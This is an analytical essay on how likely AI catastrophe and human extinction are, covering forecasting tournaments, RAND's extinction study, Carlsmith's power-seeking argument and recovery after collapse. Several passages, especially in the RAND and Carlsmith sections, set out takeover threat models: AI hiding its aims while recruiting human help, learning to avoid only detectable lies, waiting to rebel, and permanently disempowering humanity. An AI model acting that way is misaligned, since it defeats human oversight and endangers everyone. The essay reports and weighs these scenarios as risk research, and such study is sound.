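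Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One reports them exactly, and the other does the same but never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

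That goes too far, because only one event in a hundred in their example is rare. If a forecaster instead gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happened, the forecaster would look too pessimistic, since there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if 1% were right. The same test of 0.1% forecasts would take about 3,000 events. But in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said there was very little research on how accurate people are at such low probabilities. Even forecasters with a good record on rare floods and plane crashes might not be as accurate about AI.

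Forecasters also have no past frequency to rely on. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. By contrast, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction-level events have usually been either very improbable historically or without precedent. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that even the asteroid figure leaves out whether humanity could deflect the asteroid, which nobody can estimate from data. AI has caused too few deaths for a reliable trend line. Any trend line drawn anyway would, titotal expects, give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe only today's AI systems.

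### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then asked the same sample again in a different format. It first listed ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which was a 600,000-fold drop for AI. With eight billion people alive, the percentage answer for AI implies 160 million expected deaths,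 while the odds answer implies about 270.

The second answer can't be taken as the true one. Karger said that when the institute later removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction from AI was as unlikely as anything on the list. People who answer in percentages can be just as imprecise. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of extinction from AI and put it at about 15%.

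As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to probabilities than the public, and many of their members already had firm opinions, so the effect would probably be smaller. But even an effect one-thousandth the size of the public's would change an estimate by a factor of 600.

Forecasts can also be misreported. An early report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. The experts had actually been asked what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. In November 2025 readers pointed out that the answers were predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer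 as one who is 99% sure. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The panel's later forecasts of AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress don't have this problem, because each is conditional on its scenario. But combining them into one figure requires the probability of each scenario, which the vote shares don't provide.

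### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have resolved, 38 of 172 by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

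| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Multiplying the probabilities for the four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the evidence is much weaker than that because the results aren't independent. A single mistake about how fast language models would improve could produce all four misses.

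The experts' advantage didn't extend to climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and experts were further off. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which made experts more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

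Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than the public, but the typical individual did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the existing trend. The group's median was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. This improvement is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one person's forecast, at least on questions like these.

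The errors about AI progress make the superforecasters' extinction forecasts less credible, because many of the tournament's sceptics relied on powerful AI arriving late. It is harder to judge how much to correct the forecasts. Even assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters thought extinction by 2100 only a sixth as likely as the AI experts did, so correcting their timelines wouldn't make them as pessimistic as the experts.

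Much of the remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do to the world. Superforecasters expected an advanced AI system by 2060 and experts by 2046, which isn't an enormous gap. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. In the later project that brought AI sceptics and worried experts together, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Yet the two groups began about 25 percentage points apart on the risk by 2100, and the most informative question that could resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about one point of that gap.

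The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their beliefs about risk by 2100, though with 38 questions it could have missed a weak one. The tournament's results so far are a good reason to discount the superforecasters' AI timelines, but they don't help much in judging whose extinction estimate is better.

### Who answers, and why they disagree

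The Harvard event mentioned earlier is an extreme case of self-selection. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares also co-wrote, reports that the audience's median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023.

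The gap probably reflects how the Harvard question was asked as well as who attended. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. They also chose from seven ranges, only one of which lay below 5%, instead of filling in a blank. Another question allows a cleaner comparison because its wording matched earlier polls exactly. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted in the meantime, but the difference from the undergraduates is hard to explain without self-selection.

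The talk also changed people's answers. Of the 35 people who moved to a different range, 29 moved up, and the median rose to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. An hour of argument can evidently change newcomers' answers a lot, although the tournament's participants hardly changed theirs over four months of argument.

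Selection bias is harder to correct for in the tournament because it could have raised or lowered the estimates. Karger said three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the net effect is to exaggerate the risk, since people who believe in AI's power are more likely to study it and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also suspect the tournament's published medians will anchor later forecasts. That could be one reason superforecasters' long-range medians in 2026 were so close to those of 2022.

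In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted, to find the beliefs behind such forecasts. Their answers fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, expected future systems to have no goals of their own, and thought people could turn them off if they misbehaved. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

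The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field infers that better explanations would help. But experts may have read about safety because they were already worried, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came through a single fellowship programme. The worried experts knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

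More reading probably wouldn't settle the matter. In the project that paired sceptics with worried experts, participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, yet their views barely converged. Karger judged that they largely understood one another's arguments by the end. The two clusters do overlap in one respect, as 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought those risks overstated.

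### Should governments rely on these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI shouldn't be trusted. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or by deducing it from a well-tested theory, but neither is available here. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave probabilities from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100. Their written reasons contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, only the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

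Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about democracy. A government that restricts, say, the free release of AI models burdens particular people and owes them an explanation. Citing a forecast of 3% doesn't provide that explanation if the forecasters can't explain the number either. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasting as research, or to companies using it for their own decisions.

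Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who reject the numbers make forecasts anyway, in vaguer language. To call a risk "negligible" is to make a forecast, and so is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would increase the danger. Hickman worked for Metaculus, so she had a professional interest in the matter, but the point is sound. Suppose a regulator rejects a rule that would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, at a cost she considers as bad as 10,000 deaths. If she counts only the eight billion people now alive, she is acting as though the risk is below

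$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.1 \times 8 \text{ billion}} = \frac{1}{80{,}000}$$

whether or not she ever writes that down. Writing it down at least lets other people argue with it.

Hickman also notes that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class, yet governments have to judge its likelihood. Her best example of a useful forecast is Metaculus's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Several news outlets were still predicting no attack at the time. But the Ukraine forecasters could watch troops gather and learn within weeks whether they were right. Forecasters of AI extinction get no such feedback, so the success of the Ukraine forecast is weak evidence about how accurate the 3% figure is.

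Her reply shows that decisions can't avoid probabilities, but not that these particular ones are reliable. Karger sensibly suggests checking whether a decision changes when one group's figure replaces the other's. If it doesn't, the disagreement can be ignored. The decision can change in Clancy's study of dangerous biotechnology. In one version of his model, the specialists' extinction forecasts imply that science shouldn't be sped up if the long-run future is worth more than a century of present-day welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the superforecasters' figures to imply the same.

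### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), make a point that limits how low a believable estimate can go. An argument that an event is extremely unlikely might contain a mistake, and the probability of the event has to allow for that:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

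Suppose someone argues that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 30 million, the median estimate in the odds format. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 0.1% in that case, this possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original estimate. To defend 1 in 30 million, one would have to be almost certain of the argument or believe that the risk would be tiny even if the argument failed.

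The same assumptions would raise the superforecasters' figure for AI extinction by 2030, one in a million, more than tenfold, but would barely change their 0.38% for 2100. Careful forecasters may also have allowed for their own mistakes already, in which case the correction would count them twice. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's view that this kind of uncertainty often matters more than anything else in estimates of unlikely disasters. They accept the principle but draw a different lesson from it. No model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for error has to guess. A minimum estimate set this way is only as reliable as those guesses, though it still rules out casual claims of one in a billion.

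### If the extinction estimate is ten times off

These forecasts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The superforecasters' and AI experts' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, and the 25th and 75th percentiles of the experts' forecasts differ by a factor of 48. The table starts from each group's baseline in the previous section and changes only the chance of extinction. Expected deaths from catastrophes with survivors stay at 218 million for the experts and 40 million for the superforecasters.

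| The group's extinction estimate is | Experts: true chance | Experts: expected deaths from extinction | Experts: extinction's share | Superforecasters: true chance | Superforecasters: expected deaths from extinction | Superforecasters: extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 0.3% | 24 million | 10% | 0.038% | 3 million | 7% |
| Correct | 3% | 240 million | 52% | 0.38% | 30 million | 43% |
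| Ten times too low | 30% | 2.4 billion | 92% | 3.8% | 304 million | 88% |

Extinction goes from a small part of the expected deaths to nearly all of them. The bottom row also requires a higher chance of catastrophe: 39% instead of 12% for the experts, and about 5.6% instead of 2.13% for the superforecasters. Keeping the original chance of catastrophe in the top row, and assuming that the cases wrongly counted as extinction would leave survivors, would make extinction's share slightly lower, at 8% for the experts and 6% for the superforecasters.

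If the percentage format made forecasters overstate the chances of catastrophe and extinction by the same factor of ten, correcting the error would cut expected deaths by nine-tenths but leave extinction's share of them unchanged. The public gave lower estimates of both when asked for odds, but forecasters might not lower both by the same factor.

Giving some weight to the other group's forecasts also changes total expected deaths more than extinction's share of them. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that her group's reasoning is wrong and the AI experts' medians are right. Her estimate of expected deaths from AI catastrophe rises from about 70 million to 109 million, while extinction's share rises only from 43% to 47%.

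## What decides whether an AI disaster stops short of extinction?

The superforecasters' medians imply that nearly one AI catastrophe in five would end in extinction, compared with about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes and fewer than one in a hundred caused by disease. The nuclear and disease figures are easier to explain. Eight billion people live in very different places, and a hazard that could kill most of them usually weakens before it reaches the rest. A virus spreads more slowly once its potential victims are dead or avoiding one another. A nuclear war ends when neither side has warheads left or people able to launch them. Astral Codex Ten lists people in bunkers, on remote islands and in uncontacted Amazonian tribes as likely survivors. The tournament counted a catastrophe as extinction only if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, so the survival of a single town could be enough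 to prevent it.

An AI system with its own aims might search for survivors, which a virus can't do. Astral Codex Ten suggests this as a reason why participants thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. A remote island protects its residents well against a hazard that spreads blindly, but much less well against one that can find out they are there and pursue them.

The same essay describes three ways an AI catastrophe could leave survivors. People might fight a war against AI and win. An AI system might do terrible damage, for instance by helping terrorists make a biological weapon, without being capable enough to cause human extinction. Or AI might defeat humanity but let people live on in some form, which would still be irreversible if the defeat were permanent.

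### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by analysing how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

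The team came closest to ruling out nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Pathogens were harder to rule out as a cause of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors would take a death rate of about 99.99994%. The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. The main obstacle was reaching the communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the outbreak.

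The team didn't count ordinary global warming as an extinction threat either, since people could move towards the poles. But it couldn't rule out extinction from the deliberate release of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, on a scale that would leave nowhere habitable. An AI system would have to organise the production without international monitors noticing. Unlike with the other two threats, distance would offer no protection, because the gases would heat the whole planet.

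Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system could cause extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept operating after society collapsed. They also concluded that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer nevertheless thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

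A system with only some of what it needs to cause extinction could still cause a catastrophe that leaves survivors. For example, a system that controlled weapons but relied on people to run power stations might lose its electricity partway through. The Sociable, a technology news site, reported that, according to RAND's findings, AI could do considerable damage if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

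The study is good evidence that causing extinction is difficult, but weaker evidence that extinction is improbable. The team looked at three known threats, and a highly capable AI system might find others. The hypothesis was also hard to refute, because only a scenario that was *conclusively* an extinction threat would have counted against it. A scenario with a 10% chance of killing everyone wouldn't have qualified, even though it would greatly increase expected deaths.

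A commenter defending *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the study, argues that an AI system wouldn't need to hurry. If people lost control, they probably wouldn't regain it, so the system would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This weakens the argument from isolation, because an island community could wait out a two-year epidemic but not an enemy with unlimited time. But the commenter assumes that AI has already taken control, and much of the difficulty in meeting RAND's four requirements lies in getting that far. Several tournament teams also doubted that an AI system would bother to hunt down people in remote places.

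### Could AI literally kill everyone?

The same disagreement reached the news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over the danger of its work and his former colleague Hubinger gave his 10% estimate. A CNN article carried by Scripps News discussed how software could kill 8.3 billion people. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he meant the death of everyone, down to "the last human drawing the last breath", and that he thought this was the most likely outcome.

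The sceptics mostly pointed to physical obstacles. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that making a pathogen is very different from designing one and involves many delicate steps. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He added that instructions for chemical weapons have long been public, but laws and controls on materials have kept such weapons rare. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute noted that nuclear facilities are disconnected from the public internet. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, accepted that AI makes nuclear war more dangerous but said the material risk still comes from the weapons.

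Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project partly answered this by noting that scientists already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. A far more intelligent system, he said, could trick one of them into making something deadly. Soares thinks the obstacles don't matter, because he is worried about AI that improves itself until it can invent technology beyond anything people have imagined and wouldn't need to steal existing weapons. It wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. If its goals led it to acquire more computers and gave it no reason to keep the planet habitable, people would die as a side effect.

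Khlaaf objects that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, and Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". They have a point, because ruling out any one route to extinction wouldn't refute Soares's argument. But parts of it can be tested. He says the point of no return would come when robots can build power stations, factories and more robots, because people could then no longer safely switch the AI off. This condition is close to RAND's requirement that the system keep going without humans, and it looks far from met. Humanoid robots are nowhere near building one another, and according to the article, Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling them.

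Xing and Khlaaf mainly describe the constraints on present systems, while Soares is talking about systems that nobody has built. A person can consistently think that AI could hardly kill everyone today and that it might be able to in 2070. The superforecasters' medians follow the same pattern, with a much lower conditional probability of extinction before 2050 than after.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

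RAND asked whether AI could cause extinction if it tried. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021, Carlsmith (2022) also estimated how likely people are to build dangerous systems and fail to stop them. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. His argument has six steps, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

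| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Probability of reaching this step |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
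| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last two steps determine whether a disaster stops short. Multiplying 40% by 95% gives a 38% chance that a trillion-dollar AI disaster becomes an existential catastrophe. (The 36% given earlier came from rounded totals.)

That is surprisingly high for such a low damage threshold. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. His broader definition of the outcome explains some of the gap with the tournament's lower ratios, but his steps also exclude the easier cases. By the time AI has done a trillion dollars of unintended damage, safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and people have used unsafe ones despite earlier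 warnings. After so many failures, people are less likely than in an average world to stop the problem at the next step.

Carlsmith still thinks success is more likely than failure at that point. An AI system seeking power would need computing capacity, money and secrecy, and it would face opponents with AI tools of their own. Outperforming the best individual humans wouldn't necessarily mean outperforming governments and companies. People might also share power with AI systems they couldn't remove, although he doubts this would be stable. But AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling things people want, so there might be no obvious attack to resist.

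Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own estimates. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress, the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment added a group of superforecasters. The table covers the last three steps.

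| Forecaster | Over $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Last two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Anonymous engineer | 10% | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 40% | 2% |
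| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.5% |

The highest and lowest figures in the last column differ by a factor of about 190. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving AI fairly easily unless its abilities leapt ahead or many systems deceived their users together for a long time. He also thought any AI that took over might have values only slightly different from ours, so he gave the final step a probability of just 50%.

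The superforecasters' 2% may be too low even as a summary of their own views. Multiplying their answers to all six steps gives about 0.2%, but they said 1% when asked for the overall probability. Dividing that 1% by their probability of reaching trillion-dollar damage, about 10%, gives a ratio nearer to 10% than 2%. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, so adding steps to an argument tends to lower the overall probability. Soares, one of the reviewers, objected that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right, and put the overall risk above 77%.

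These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith's estimate was 5%, but it varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the individual steps.

### Do smaller disasters prevent larger ones?

The anonymous engineer put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at only 10%, but the chance that such damage would lead to disempowerment at 90%. The first figure was low because the engineer was optimistic about early warnings. If people usually learn from small failures, AI will rarely do a trillion dollars of damage, and when it does, that learning has probably failed.

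The 2026 expert panel disagreed about whether such warnings would lead to protective rules in time to prevent a catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, though, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives society less time to adapt.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that widely used AI systems share a dangerous flaw, and that the flaw, if nobody removes it, has a 30% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Let $w$ be the chance that a smaller disaster reveals the flaw in time, and $r$ the chance that people then remove it:

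$$P(\text{irreversible disaster}) = 10\% \times (1 - wr) \times 30\%$$

| Case | Flaw revealed ($w$) | Flaw then removed ($r$) | Irreversible disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 80% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Effective response | 80% | 75% | 1.2% |
| Flaw mostly hidden | 20% | 75% | 2.6% |
| Failures everywhere at once | 80% | 10% | 2.8% |

Out of 1,000 worlds like this, 100 have the flaw. With an effective response, 80 of those get a warning and people repair the flaw in 60. The flaw remains in the other 40, and 12 of them end in irreversible disaster, compared with 30 of the 100 if nobody had responded. Most of that benefit disappears if the flaw stays hidden or the failures come too close together for anyone to react.

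Carlsmith suggests that visible failures may become rarer just as AI systems become more dangerous, because a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice. Soares's review added that only a narrow range of ability may lie between AI too weak to do serious damage and AI too strong to stop. Carlsmith also suggests that failures could cluster. A system might behave well for years because rebellion is too risky, then rebel once other AI systems have thrown society into disorder.

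A repair that hides a flaw can be worse than one that visibly fails. Carlsmith notes that if developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Suppose that in the example only a quarter of repairs are real and the rest merely hide the flaw. People are reassured and give the systems more control, which raises the chance of irreversible disaster in those cases from 30% to 40%. The total chance is then 3.0% again, the same as with no warnings.

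Societies have responded strongly to some dangers and weakly to others. Carlsmith points out that accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, probably by more than was sensible. But greenhouse gas emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus on global warming by the 1980s. AI seems closer to climate change in that many competing companies and countries gain from carrying on. However, a sudden AI disaster would be easier to trace to its cause than climate change, which could make a quick response more likely.

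Governments may restrict AI before a disaster happens. The median expert and superforecaster on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is sooner than they expected a major harm event. In June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. Researchers are also looking for signs of danger that don't depend on accidents. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three indicators based on models of populations and ecosystems.

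Effective warnings could raise the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, causes extinction, because they prevent some kinds of catastrophe more than others. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a gradual catastrophe, with a 10% chance of causing extinction, and a 4% chance of a sudden one, with a 55% chance of causing extinction. The totals are 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, which match the forecasts of the tournament's AI experts. If warnings prevent three-quarters of the gradual catastrophes and none of the sudden ones, the chance of catastrophe halves to 6%, but the chance of extinction falls only to 2.4%. The probability of extinction given a catastrophe therefore rises from 25% to 40%. A forecaster who lowers her estimate of AI catastrophe because she trusts warnings should lower her estimate of extinction by a smaller proportion.

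## Would humanity recover from an AI disaster that leaves survivors?

An AI disaster can spare billions of people and still be irreversible. If the survivors never rebuild, or live from then on under a power they can't remove, the disaster belongs in the irreversible tail alongside extinction. Subtracting the extinction forecast from the catastrophe forecast therefore overstates the chance of a survivable disaster. To correct it, let $r$ be the probability that a disaster with survivors proves permanent. Then

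$$P(\text{irreversible}) = P(\text{extinction}) + r \times \left[P(\text{catastrophe}) - P(\text{extinction})\right]$$

The table applies this to the 2022 tournament's medians for 2100.

| $r$ | AI experts: irreversible | AI experts: survivable | Superforecasters: irreversible | Superforecasters: survivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 9% | 0.38% | 1.75% |
| 5% | 3.45% | 8.55% | 0.47% | 1.66% |
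| 20% | 4.8% | 7.2% | 0.73% | 1.40% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 1.08% | 1.05% |

The first row shows the simple subtraction. With $r$ at 20%, the experts' irreversible tail grows by 60% and the superforecasters' nearly doubles. The superforecasters' tail grows more because extinction made up a smaller part of their catastrophe risk. The catastrophe kills the same number of people in every row, so $r$ matters only to someone who thinks a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one.

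### Rebuilding after a collapse

Most catastrophes with survivors would probably leave billions of them. Under the power law that fits the AI experts' medians, only about one in six would kill more than half of humanity. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse even if half the population died, provided that infrastructure and the climate stayed intact. Most of the experts she spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that food, water and power systems would all fail everywhere. A few disagreed, and those who expect collapse often point out that a global economy built for efficiency is vulnerable to large shocks.

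Rodriguez then supposes that the systems fail. Food and other goods already in shops and storage would keep a shrinking number of people alive for one to ten years. She expects that by then several tens of millions would be able to live by farming, hunting and gathering. Between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already, and many of them could continue farming.

Her most extreme case kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000, and she still thinks extinction fairly unlikely. The survivors would live in scattered groups, so a drought that wiped out one would spare others. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all do is

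$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.03\%$$

or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Both numbers are above the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000, so a disaster that left 8,000 people would have counted as one with survivors, even though she would expect them to die out.

Staying alive is easier than rebuilding, and Rodriguez sets aside long stagnation, permanent dystopia and a second catastrophe. The case for rebuilding relies more on history. Ord argues that isolated peoples founded civilisations several times over, without ruins to scavenge for metal, so survivors of a modern collapse should be able to do so too. William MacAskill is similarly optimistic in his book *What We Owe The Future*. According to the video channel A Happier World's summary of his chapter on collapse, the Black Death did little to hold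 back Europe's technology or economy, although the population took two centuries to recover. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. If 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have machines, written knowledge and probably some engineers.

These cases are encouraging but small. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and no collapse in history has killed more than a fifth of the world's people. Some recoveries were also very slow. Rome did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after the western empire fell. Humans lived without modern technology for most of their history, but survivors may not have the skills to do the same. Rodriguez describes how the more than 100 explorers of the Franklin Expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died because they couldn't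 hunt as the local Inuit did.

Industry would be harder to restart than farming. The survivors would probably need coal before they could make solar panels or wind turbines, and people are rapidly using up the coal that is easy to reach. A Happier World still expects them to succeed, perhaps after centuries, but a long recovery leaves more time for a second disaster. If each century carried a 5% chance of a disaster that killed the remaining survivors, a recovery lasting five centuries would fail about 23% of the time.

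Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, considers permanent collapse unlikely but impossible to rule out. In a comment under the channel's summary, he argues that it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. If those systems also proved permanent, the disaster would be irreversible even if people rebuilt every factory.

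All this suggests that $r$ is low for most collapses, but the research behind it is thin. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on recovery than anyone else. Yet by her own account she spent only five to ten hours on how people would live without modern food, water and power, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

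A rough estimate comes from a 2023 project that paired AI sceptics with worried experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes one sceptic, under the name Blake, who gave a 1.5% chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Blake gave a 0.2% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, which the project defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Blake therefore seems to have thought that at most about one in eight disasters that kill at least 60% of humanity would be irreversible. Some of those would be extinctions, so Blake's $r$ must be lower still. One person's forecast is weak evidence, but this one concerns collapses caused by AI.

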